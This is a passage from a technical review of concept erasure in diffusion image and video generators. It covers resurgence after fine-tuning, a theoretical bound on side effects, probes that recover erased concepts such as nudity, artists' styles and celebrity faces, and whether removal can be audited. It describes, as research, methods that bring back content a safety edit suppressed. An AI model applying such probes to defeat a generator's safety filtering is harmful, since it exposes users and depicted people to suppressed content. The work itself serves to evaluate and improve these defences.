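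Golf clubs, tees and driving ranges are more closely related to golf balls than lobsters are to cars. A model never trained on golf balls, if fine-tuned on those pictures and on tennis and soccer balls, might generate a small white ball for "golf ball on tee at sunrise" that the classifier accepts. Running the same fine-tuning on such a model would show how much of the 54% to discount. The problem is worse for art styles, because the fine-tuning pictures for Van Gogh included Impressionism, Expressionism and Fauvism, which share much with his work. After fine-tuning, his style appeared in 44% of images for ESD-u, up from 8%, and in 70% for SalUn, up from 15%.

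That explanation is less plausible for a single photograph, because a model can't learn one exact portrait from pictures of other people. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 photographs one after another from a model trained on faces, then checked whether the earlier deletions had lasted. Of the photographs a model had at first forgotten, 54% were recoverable again by the end with EraseDiff, 50% with ReTrack and 8% with SISS, although no later step reused those photographs.

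Kim and colleagues could partly predict which photographs would return. Immediately after each deletion, they searched for a slightly altered version of the photograph that the model denoised more easily. Photographs for which this search found a large improvement were more likely to return later. The size of the improvement correctly distinguished a photograph that returned from one that did not 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% by chance. The models that later reproduced a photograph therefore already differed from the others when they passed the test.

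None of these studies of unrelated training includes gradient ascent or task vectors, the two methods with the best claim to destroy a concept.

### Why unrelated training brings concepts back

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified diffusion model whose noise prediction is a matrix $W$ times the noisy image. The erased concept occupies certain directions in the space of images, and $P_C$ is the projection onto them. In those directions, the gradient of the denoising loss is

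$$P_C\nabla_W L = 2P_CW\Sigma_t-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the fine-tuning images with noise added. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume that the erasure was complete, so that $P_CW=0$ and the first term vanishes. The second term remains, so fine-tuning makes the weights in the erased directions nonzero again. From a bound on this gradient, they conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased directions.

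But nonzero weights alone do not produce pictures of the concept. The second term comes from the added noise, which varies in every direction regardless of the training images. If those images don't vary in the concept's directions, training ends with $P_CW=P_C/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. With these weights, the model treats everything in those directions as noise and removes it, so it has learned not to draw the concept. The calculation also starts from a matrix that retains nothing of the concept, and a never-trained model in the same state would follow the same path, so the calculation can't explain why training on pictures of lobsters brings back cars.

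More likely, the erased concept returns because fine-tuning repairs the edit's side effects. An edit such as ESD's changes weights that the network also uses for other concepts, which makes its predictions for those concepts slightly worse. Fine-tuning on good pictures of roses corrects these errors and pushes the shared weights back towards their old values, which weakens the suppression of cars. This would also explain why UCE is so stable, since its edit does little harm to other concepts and leaves less to repair. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by measuring whether fine-tuning moves the weights back towards those of the original model.

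### A fragile edit or retained knowledge?

A defender of these methods could reply that resurgence only shows that the edit was fragile. A brief edit moves the weights a short distance, and later training happens to move them back. On this view, the model did lose the concept for a while, and the concept's return is better evidence of how close the edited weights were to the originals than of what knowledge the model retained.

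*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind the language-model study, rejects the distinction. It argues that most unlearning methods barely change the weights and leave the structure behind an ability in place. Fine-tuning then reconnects the suppressed inputs and outputs to that structure, which is easier than relearning the ability. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes something similar in image classifiers, where many methods appear to succeed mainly because the last layer's features no longer match the classifier that uses them.

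However, a fragile edit could also disable the structure itself. Suppose the edit shifts many shared weights slightly, so that the features for churches stop working and the features for roses work a little worse. The model then can't draw or properly denoise a church under any prompt, including the null prompt, until someone retrains it. This meets Lu and colleagues' definition of destruction. Training on roses then corrects the shift, and the model can draw churches again.

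Resurgence shows that the weights still contained most of the information needed to draw churches, since a model never trained on churches would not start drawing them after the same training on roses. By the retraining and relearning definitions, the edit had not removed the concept, however thoroughly it had disabled it. Resurgence does not prove avoidance, though, because churches might have been improbable under every prompt before the new training began.

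Measuring the denoising error could distinguish these cases. A tester would measure an EraseDiff model's null-prompt error on photographs of cars before and during its training on trout and lobsters. If the error were close to the original model's before this training, the edit would have left the knowledge usable and changed only the response to prompts. If the error started as high as a never-trained model's and fell during the unrelated training, the edit would have disabled the knowledge without removing the information.

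## Does damage to related concepts show that knowledge was destroyed?

Damage to other concepts is weak evidence of destruction, because edits that leave the generator's knowledge in place can cause just as much of it. The case for reading it as a mark of destruction starts from a correlation in Lu and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods that best resisted learned embeddings were also the worst at drawing objects they were meant to keep:

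| Erased with | Erased object, learned embedding | Unrelated objects, by name |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |

Lu and colleagues suggest that destructive methods distort the model's likelihoods more and so harm other concepts too. STEREO doesn't fit this explanation well, because it does as much damage as gradient ascent but is much less resistant to the completion probe, in which the original model starts the image. Task vectors do less damage than STEREO and resist that probe better.

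### A lower limit on side effects

Wang and colleagues, in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some damage is unavoidable whatever the method. They record the activations of one cross-attention layer halfway through sampling and average them into a single vector per prompt. The prompts that produce horses give a cloud of such vectors. Drawing a ball of radius $\rho$ around each vector turns the cloud into a region, $\mathcal R_{\text{horse}}$, and every other concept has a region of its own. The entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover:

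$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal R_{\text{horse}}\cap\bigcup_{c'\neq\text{horse}}\mathcal R_{c'}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal R_{\text{horse}}\big)}$$

Nobody can compute such volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues take 50 prompts per concept and count how many of the target's vectors lie close to a vector of some neighbouring concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the estimate is 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog. Their theorem is

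$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate at which any prompt may still produce the target, as in $\varepsilon$-robust unlearning, and $\gamma$ is the limit on how far the edit may move the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. The smoothness constant $L$ is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activation vector moves by one unit. With the paper's estimate of $L=0.174$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, erasing horses must move other concepts' activations by at least 4.4 units on average, and erasing castles must move them by at least 1.5.

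The proof has three steps:

1. Take a prompt that always produces a horse in the original model. After the edit it does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. A share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts have activations inside the horse region, and the edit moves these at least as far.
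3. Counting the movement of all the remaining prompts as zero, the average movement is still at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

### Where the proof is weakest

The smoothness assumption has to hold between the original and the edited model, but Wang and colleagues tested it only within the original. They changed the prompt, for instance from "horse" to "stallion" or "castle", and found no pair that broke the limit. An edit can also change layers after the measured one, so that the picture changes while the measured activation stays the same. SEOT, a method that adjusts the text embedding during sampling, had no measurable effect at one of the layers they examined, though it kept castles out of 98% of images. Wang and colleagues let $L$ account for any other changes in the network. The inequality may then still hold, but $L$ could be very large, which would put the limit on damage close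 to zero.

The proof's second assumption is that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. This already follows from smoothness for horse prompts, but not for donkey prompts. A donkey prompt and a horse prompt can give nearly the same average activation at one layer and still produce different animals. The edited model receives the whole prompt, so in principle it could move one activation and leave the other alone. The proof rules this out without an argument when it extends the minimum to nearby activations "by continuity". In practice, edits do affect related concepts. When the TRUST method erased horses, activations moved by 15.8 units for horse prompts, 8.8 for ponies, donkeys and deer, and 3.1 for castles and cars. All six methods in this test moved related concepts more than unrelated ones, but this doesn't show that every possible method must.

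The appendix adds a third assumption, that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. This is hard to accept, because $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, not of the other prompts. The vocabulary in the experiments has 64 concepts besides horse, seven of which count as its neighbours. If the prompts are spread evenly, about 11% of them concern a neighbour, far short of the 81% required for the proof. The assumption would be more plausible if the average covered only the neighbours.

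Even a sound bound on how far the activations move wouldn't show that the pictures get worse. Smoothness limits how much the pictures can change for a given movement of the activations, but it doesn't require them to change at all. For example, reordering a network's hidden channels and adjusting the connecting weights to match can make the activations very different while leaving the pictures exactly the same. Finding out whether pictures of donkeys get worse therefore takes an experiment.

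### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues erased the five concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods. They tried to bring each concept back with indirect prompts, which describe its usual surroundings without naming it, such as a jockey at a racetrack. They also asked for neighbouring concepts by name, and for unrelated things such as a cactus. The last two columns below give the erased model's success as a percentage of the original model's:

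| Method | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEOT | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 20.9% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| UCE | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
| RECE | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.2% |

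Averaged over the concepts, no method both kept the target out of more than 90% of the images generated from prompts that named it and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. Robustness and preservation therefore trade off, but only loosely. Safe Latent Diffusion did better than STEREO on every measure, so much of STEREO's damage wasn't necessary to resist these prompts. (STEREO is also built to resist optimised embeddings, which this experiment didn't include.) When the target was castles, AdvUnlearn never generated them from prompts that named them, generated them from 1% of indirect prompts and preserved 83% of the neighbours.

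A routine quality check can miss this kind of damage. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports a CLIP score of 24.74 for STEREO on general image generation, close to the original model's 25.75.

The damage grew with entanglement, at least for STEREO. STEREO preserved 31.96% of the neighbouring concepts after erasing castle, 27.60% after cat, 14.71% after horse, 13.75% after bear and 1.81% after dog, which matches the order of their estimated entanglement, $\kappa$. With five more targets, from snake to car, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

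Wang and colleagues also test the formula directly. For STEREO, they divide $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by the measured movement of the neighbours' activations, and the resulting values of $L$ agree within 7.8% across all five concepts. The agreement is weak support for the formula because the estimates of $\kappa$ come from one layer and the movements from another. With the estimates they report for the second layer, where $\kappa$ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, the implied $L$ varies more than threefold.

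There is less evidence from newer models. In SDXL, ESD preserved 90.9% of neighbouring concepts for cat, 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog. These results are again in order of entanglement, but they cover only one method and three concepts. The estimate of $\kappa$ for castle was 0.72 in SDXL instead of 0.27. In FLUX, which processes text and image jointly, ESD preserved only 36% to 41% of the neighbours but at least 95% of the unrelated concepts. The damage is selective, but the estimate of $\kappa$ was near 1 even for an airplane and a teapot, so the FLUX results can't be used to test the formula.

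### When the neighbours belong to the target

All five of dog's neighbours are dogs. Four of horse's seven are mares, stallions, foals and ponies, and mares alone account for 0.78 of horse's estimated entanglement of 0.81. For these targets, the theorem mostly means that a model cannot lose dogs and keep labradors. Most of cat's and castle's neighbours are different things, such as tigers and cathedrals. STEREO preserved 27.60% of cat's neighbours and 31.96% of castle's, a small difference given that their estimated entanglement is 0.77 and 0.27. Some of the trend across the five targets may therefore reflect how many of the neighbours were instances of the target.

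Other benchmarks differ on which related concepts should be erased. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts a car as something that should disappear along with "vehicle". When subclasses count as erasure targets, the six methods it tests show almost no trade-off between erasing the target and preserving other concepts. RECE erased the most and preserved 57.6% of the other concepts, while SPM erased the least and preserved 53.3%. The original model scored 92.2%.

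"Kitten" is a neighbour to preserve for Wang and colleagues, but Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *EraseBench*, treat it as another name for the erased cat. They score such names separately from lookalikes such as tigers and lynxes:

| Erased with | Other names for the target | Similar-looking concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 50.5% | 65.9% |
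| AdvUnlearn | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 20.0% | 65.4% |

ESD and Receler did the same damage to the lookalikes, although Receler suppressed the target far more thoroughly. A tester could not have distinguished the two methods from that damage alone.

### The same damage with the knowledge intact

Safe Latent Diffusion and SAeUron both damage related concepts without changing the model's weights. At the strong setting in Wang and colleagues' experiment, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the model's success with related concepts by 41%. SAeUron, which suppresses selected internal features during sampling, preserved only 4.3% of the concepts related to "dog", close to STEREO's 1.8%.

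UCE is an even clearer case because it changes only how text reaches the generator, so all the damage it does comes from sending the generator the wrong text signals. When Bui and colleagues used it to erase five of ten object classes at once, the model's accuracy on the five it was meant to keep fell from 78.0% to 23.4%. Lu and colleagues measured 52.2% after gradient ascent, although they erased one concept at a time.

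Strong steering can thus do as much harm as destruction, and the amount of harm depends heavily on the anchor, the concept toward which the model is steered. Bui and colleagues erased the same concept with seven different anchors. Redirecting "English springer" to a similar breed, the Clumber spaniel, harmed other concepts far less than redirecting it to something unrelated or to the null prompt. A synonym did even less harm but hardly erased anything. Their own method, which searches for a suitable anchor, kept 73.6% accuracy on the five preserved classes, compared with 41.2% for ESD, and suppressed the erased classes slightly better when they were prompted by name. Because the damage depends so much on the choice of anchor, it is not a reliable measure of how much knowledge was destroyed.

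Some concepts also get worse after almost any erasure. Bell cotes (small bell shelters on a roof) and oboes did so even when the erased concept was Taylor Swift. The original model drew them recognisably in only about 60% of images. It seems to have learned such concepts so weakly that any change to its weights harms them.

### What would a model without horses lose?

A model trained without horses might draw donkeys very well. It would still learn about legs, hooves and manes from donkeys, zebras and deer, and those features would never have been shared with horses. It might draw rare animals slightly worse. If the training data contain only a few dozen mules, the original model may draw mules partly from what it learned about horses. No one has measured this loss for a text-to-image model. The small CIFAR-10 models were retrained without airplanes, but their published score covers the other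 nine classes together and could hide a loss on birds.

Suppose the model without horses drew donkeys 95% as well as the original, and a model with horses erased by STEREO drew them 15% as well. Missing knowledge of horses could explain only 5 points of the loss. The other 80 would have to come from the edit, which either destroyed knowledge of donkeys or steered donkey prompts elsewhere. Heavy damage is therefore a sign that the edit was imprecise, since a perfectly precise removal of horses would cause almost none. After STEREO erased horses, even unrelated concepts kept only 27% of their original success, a loss that missing knowledge of horses alone could not explain.

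Wang and colleagues apply their bound to any model that meets the robustness condition, however it was made, so it should also cover one trained without horses. But a separate training run arranges a network's hidden features differently, which greatly changes the activations for every prompt. A model trained without horses could therefore easily satisfy the bound and still draw donkeys perfectly.

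The probes for erased concepts would also work on related concepts that the edit damaged. A tester could search for an embedding that makes the STEREO model draw donkeys, or measure the model's null-prompt denoising error on photographs of donkeys. If donkeys came back easily, most of the damage was steering. If they didn't, and the denoising error had risen in a way that no simple rescaling could correct, the edit had probably destroyed features that donkeys share with horses. Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured the damage only with ordinary prompts, which can't distinguish these two cases.

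## What can the success or failure of a probe prove?

A successful probe shows that an erased model can turn whatever the probe supplied into the target concept. A failed probe shows only that one search found nothing. To judge how much either result bears on retained knowledge, a tester has to know how often the same probe succeeds on models that certainly kept the concept and on models that certainly lack it. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a success:

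$$\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{lost}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{lost})}\times\frac{P(\text{kept})}{P(\text{lost})}$$

Even when a probe has almost no false positives, its failure can be weak evidence that a model lost the concept. Suppose a probe succeeds on 80% of models that kept the concept. If it also succeeds on 60% of models that lost it, a success multiplies the odds that a model kept the concept by about 1.3, and a failure halves them. If it succeeds on 1% of models that lost the concept, a success multiplies those odds by 80, but a failure divides them by only about five.

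Researchers often draw conclusions from both a probe's success and its failure. Lu and colleagues took high scores on two text-based searches as a sign of residual knowledge in UCE and ESD-x, and low scores as a sign of "thorough removal" by STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent. The inference from low scores is much weaker, and it is undermined by other probes that partly recovered erased concepts from STEREO models.

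### Adding a direction from the original model

SAE-Audit, a method that Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, illustrates both problems. It changes an erased model's internal activations while it draws, in these steps:

1. Run the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog.
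2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations. This small network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.
3. At each of three layers, pick ten features that respond to "cat" in the original model and respond less after erasure.
4. Combine their directions, weighted by the original model's average difference between cat and dog prompts, into one vector $v$ per layer.

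During sampling, the tester replaces each activation $h$ at those layers with $h+\alpha v$. The vector is the same for every prompt, image position and denoising step. The tester chooses the strength $\alpha$ on one set of scenes and measures recovery on another. As a control, Shi and colleagues put the same weights on randomly chosen features. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept:

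| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | Random direction, highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 | 76 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 | 79 | 62 | 8 |
| Nudity | 91 | 71 | 48 | 59 | 6 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 | 55 | 78 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

These figures are somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the layers, and the table shows the better result for each case, chosen on the same scenes used for testing. The samples are also small (14 of 19 images for cats after ESD-x and 3 of 31 after ESD-u). The team later rebuilt the UCE cat experiment with new scenes and every setting fixed in advance. The direction then produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 images, and the random direction in none. The original model produced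 one in only 21 of 48, partly because this test kept the prompts on which it failed, which the earlier test had dropped.

### What the direction brings with it

Shi and colleagues do not rule out three explanations. The edit may have weakened a signal the later layers can still use. The added direction may affect the image through a path that bypasses the edit. Or the edited model may build the concept from information the direction supplied.

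Comparison with the random direction can't settle which of the two explanations is right, because that direction carries no information about cats. It only rules out that any direction of that size would have worked. An earlier version of the cat direction shows how much a chosen direction contributes. When Shi and colleagues added it to an ESD-x model and prompted for dogs, 29 of 40 images contained a detectable cat, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one. Recognisable dogs fell from 32 to 20. The prompt didn't mention a cat, so the instruction to draw one evidently came from the direction.

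However, a direction can't contain a picture of a cat. It has at most 1,280 numbers at each of three layers, and every position in the image receives the same numbers, so they can't specify where the ears and legs go. The network has to supply the arrangement. If a whole, well-placed cat appears, the direction is therefore unlikely to have created it alone, but a model that had learned only dogs and foxes might need only a little information from the direction to produce a cat.

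This probe would be harder than others to test on a model never trained on the erased concept. Separate training runs arrange internal features differently, so a vector that represents "cat" in the original model would probably be meaningless in the other one. A tester would first have to learn a translation between the two models, using concepts both were trained on. If the probe then failed, a bad translation could be the reason.

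For most of these models, part of the answer was known before the test, because every method except ESD-u had changed only cross-attention weights in the versions that Shi and colleagues used. All the other layers were still those of the original model. UCE leaves the generator's knowledge in place by construction, so a cat from a UCE model mainly confirms that the probe can work. ESD-u is more informative, but its results are mixed. The probe restored every bicycle but few cats. The edit may have damaged what the model knew about cats. But ESD-u also changed the layers that receive the added vector, so the same vector may no longer mean "cat" there. The study didn't include gradient ascent or task vectors.

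### Why a failed search proves little

These sparse directions never brought back Monet's style, whichever of the six methods had erased it. One of the six was UCE, which can't have removed the style from the generator, so the probe must have missed knowledge that was there. Shi and colleagues then tried a simpler direction, the average difference between activations for Monet prompts and neutral prompts, without selecting features. With it, the detector found Monet in 88% of the ESD-u model's images, compared with 47% of the original model's. The higher rate suggests that the detector was responding mostly to brushwork, and Shi and colleagues describe the images as having the brushwork without the composition.

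The choice of layers matters just as much. After erasure with SDErasure, cats returned in 81% of images under one layer-selection rule and 6% under the other. After erasure with ESD-u, bicycles returned in 3% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Shi and colleagues also copied the original model's complete activations into the erased model at three layers, but this recovered neither nudity from ESD-u nor Van Gogh from ESD-x. Learned word embeddings recovered nudity in 40% of images and Van Gogh in 100%. They conclude that a failure at particular layers is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

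A direction may also be faulty from the start. Shi and colleagues warn that features chosen by correlation can destroy the concept when added to the original model at full strength. If such a direction then fails on the erased model, the failure is not evidence about what that model knows. They designed a check for this problem but did not apply it to the main results.

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, also say that failure to recover a concept from a text-to-video model doesn't prove complete removal. Their probe is a version of textual inversion, fitted to reference videos that the original model generated. They applied it to CogVideoX-2B after T2VUnlearning, a fine-tuning method, had reduced the rate of detected nudity from 56.1% to 19.6%. When the search started from the erased concept's own word, the rate rose to 28.9%. When it started from a random point, the rate was 19.4%, so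 a tester who had tried only random starting points might have reported that the erasure was robust.

Xie and colleagues also tested SAFREE, which suppresses concepts during generation and leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge was certainly still there. SAFREE cut the recognition of ten objects from 56.2% to 14.5%, and the probe raised it only to 19.5%. Lost knowledge can't explain the remaining gap of 37 points. The probe's low result after T2VUnlearning, 10.3%, up from 7.4%, can't establish a loss of knowledge either. Xie and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. When the probe failed to restore Donald Trump's face in CogVideoX-5B, they concluded that too little residual capacity remained.

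They also argue that, because the weights are frozen, anything recovered must already have been stored in them. *TINA+* shows that this doesn't hold for probes in general, since it produced successful reconstructions from a random network. A word embedding holds far fewer numbers than starting noise, so it can add less information, but it still carries some from the reference videos.

### When the detector and the viewer disagree

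A detector can register a recovery that a person would not recognise. For example, the perfect scores for bicycles came from prompts that asked for a person with a bicycle. Shi and colleagues used the same detector to look for people, and it found a person in at least 99% of the original and erased models' images. It found one in only 1% of the images that received the perfect bicycle scores, because repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture. This risk is predictable, since they chose the strength that gave the highest average detector score.

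The Seurat results depend on the labels available to the detector. When it chose among 40 artists and five general labels, it assigned 94% of the probed images to Seurat after erasure with ESD-x. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", that figure fell to 19%, while the figure for the original model fell only from 88% to 75%. The probe had mostly restored dots of colour. In other failures, it restored cat fur without a cat, or the shape of a Stormtrooper's helmet without the markings, but the detector's threshold excluded those images.

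Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a detector responds, whether the scene survives and whether the image shows the concept. For cats erased with UCE, they also asked three people to judge 20 images per condition. The raters recognised a cat in 12 images with the chosen direction and 2 with a random one. The rest of the scene also matched the prompt in 10 and 1 of these, respectively. This is better evidence than the detector's score, but it covers one concept and one erasure method.

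In the video experiments, people and automatic measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. Annotators judged whether the concept was recognisably present, and a higher score means that it was more so:

| Model and method | Concept | Automatic measure, before and after the probe | Human score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, T2VUnlearning | Ten objects | 7.4% → 10.3% recognised | 0.70 → 0.52 |
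| CogVideoX-2B, T2VUnlearning | Two politicians | 0.27 → 0.29 face similarity | 0.83 → 0.55 |
| CogVideoX-5B, T2VUnlearning | Two politicians | 0.09 → 0.04 face similarity | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Wan2.2-5B, SAFREE | Nudity | 45.8% → 51.7% detected | 0.70 → 1.27 |

In the first two rows, the automatic metrics show a small recovery, but people saw less of the concept after the probe. Xie and colleagues attribute this to known differences between automatic metrics and human judgment. Human recognition is closer to what the probe is meant to establish, though, so these rows are poor evidence of recovery. The human scores are not very reliable either, since agreement between annotators in these tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

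Automatic measures can also give conflicting results. When Rusanovsky and colleagues shuffled a church picture, a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, while CLIP similarity to the word fell by only 10%.

### Can anyone certify removal from the weights?

If no probe can certify removal, an auditor might hope to find a property of the weights that does. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no such property can show whether a model learned from a particular training example. Their argument starts from the ordinary training step, which averages gradients over a batch of $b$ examples:

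$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only the average gradient affects the new weights, so two different batches with the same average gradient lead to the same model. Suppose a developer has promised to remove one photograph and has kept a log of the training. The developer can replace every logged batch that contained the photograph with one that doesn't contain it but produces almost the same update. The forged log then describes a way to reach the same weights without the photograph, and an auditor who recomputes each step, allowing for small numerical errors, will accept it even though the model hasn't changed.

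Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to verify the procedure instead of the finished model. They suggest verifiable computation, in which the developer proves that a particular program ran.

The result covers single training examples, not whole concepts. One church photograph has many close substitutes, but it would be far harder to replace every church with barns and still reproduce every weight update. Even if someone managed it, the model would draw churches as well as before. The argument therefore limits what an auditor can infer from the weights about a model's training history. The auditor can still establish what the model can draw, which depends on the weights, the input and the sampler.

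We can sometimes prove in this way that a model retains knowledge of a concept, as the algebra of an invertible UCE edit shows. Proving that the knowledge is gone is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every embedding, partial image and sampling procedure, and perhaps further training. A narrower claim is easy to support. If 30,000 images generated from the null prompt contain no churches, the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but only for that prompt and sampler, and only if the detector doesn't miss any churches.

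*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise calls definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model "generally not auditable". It proposes a statistical independence criterion that an auditor can check on outputs, and proves that meeting it implies approximate unlearning if the model also stays useful. For an image generator, checking ordinary outputs would still not show what the weights could produce under a different procedure.

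### Controls for a probe

A tester can't eliminate these errors, but can measure many of them by running the same probe under other conditions:

| Control | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The probe's input already contains the picture, and no learned knowledge is needed | TINA recovered Van Gogh's style in 60% of attempts |
| Random direction of the same size | Any disturbance would have pushed the image over the detector's threshold | Bicycles "returned" in 44% of SDErasure images, against 81% with the chosen direction |
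| Direction for the wrong concept | Any meaningful direction works, or the detector accepts anything roughly similar | Average recovery was 4%, against 40% with the right concept |
| Original model | The detector misses genuine examples, or the probe harms the concept even where the knowledge is intact | The detector accepted only 47% of the original model's Monets |
| Erased model known to keep the concept, such as UCE | The tester mistakes a weak search for lost knowledge | SAE-Audit recovered no Monets from UCE |
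| Never-trained model | A competent model builds the concept from the probe's input and from related things it has learned | Textual inversion failed to produce Van Gogh's style in Blank Canvas Diffusion |
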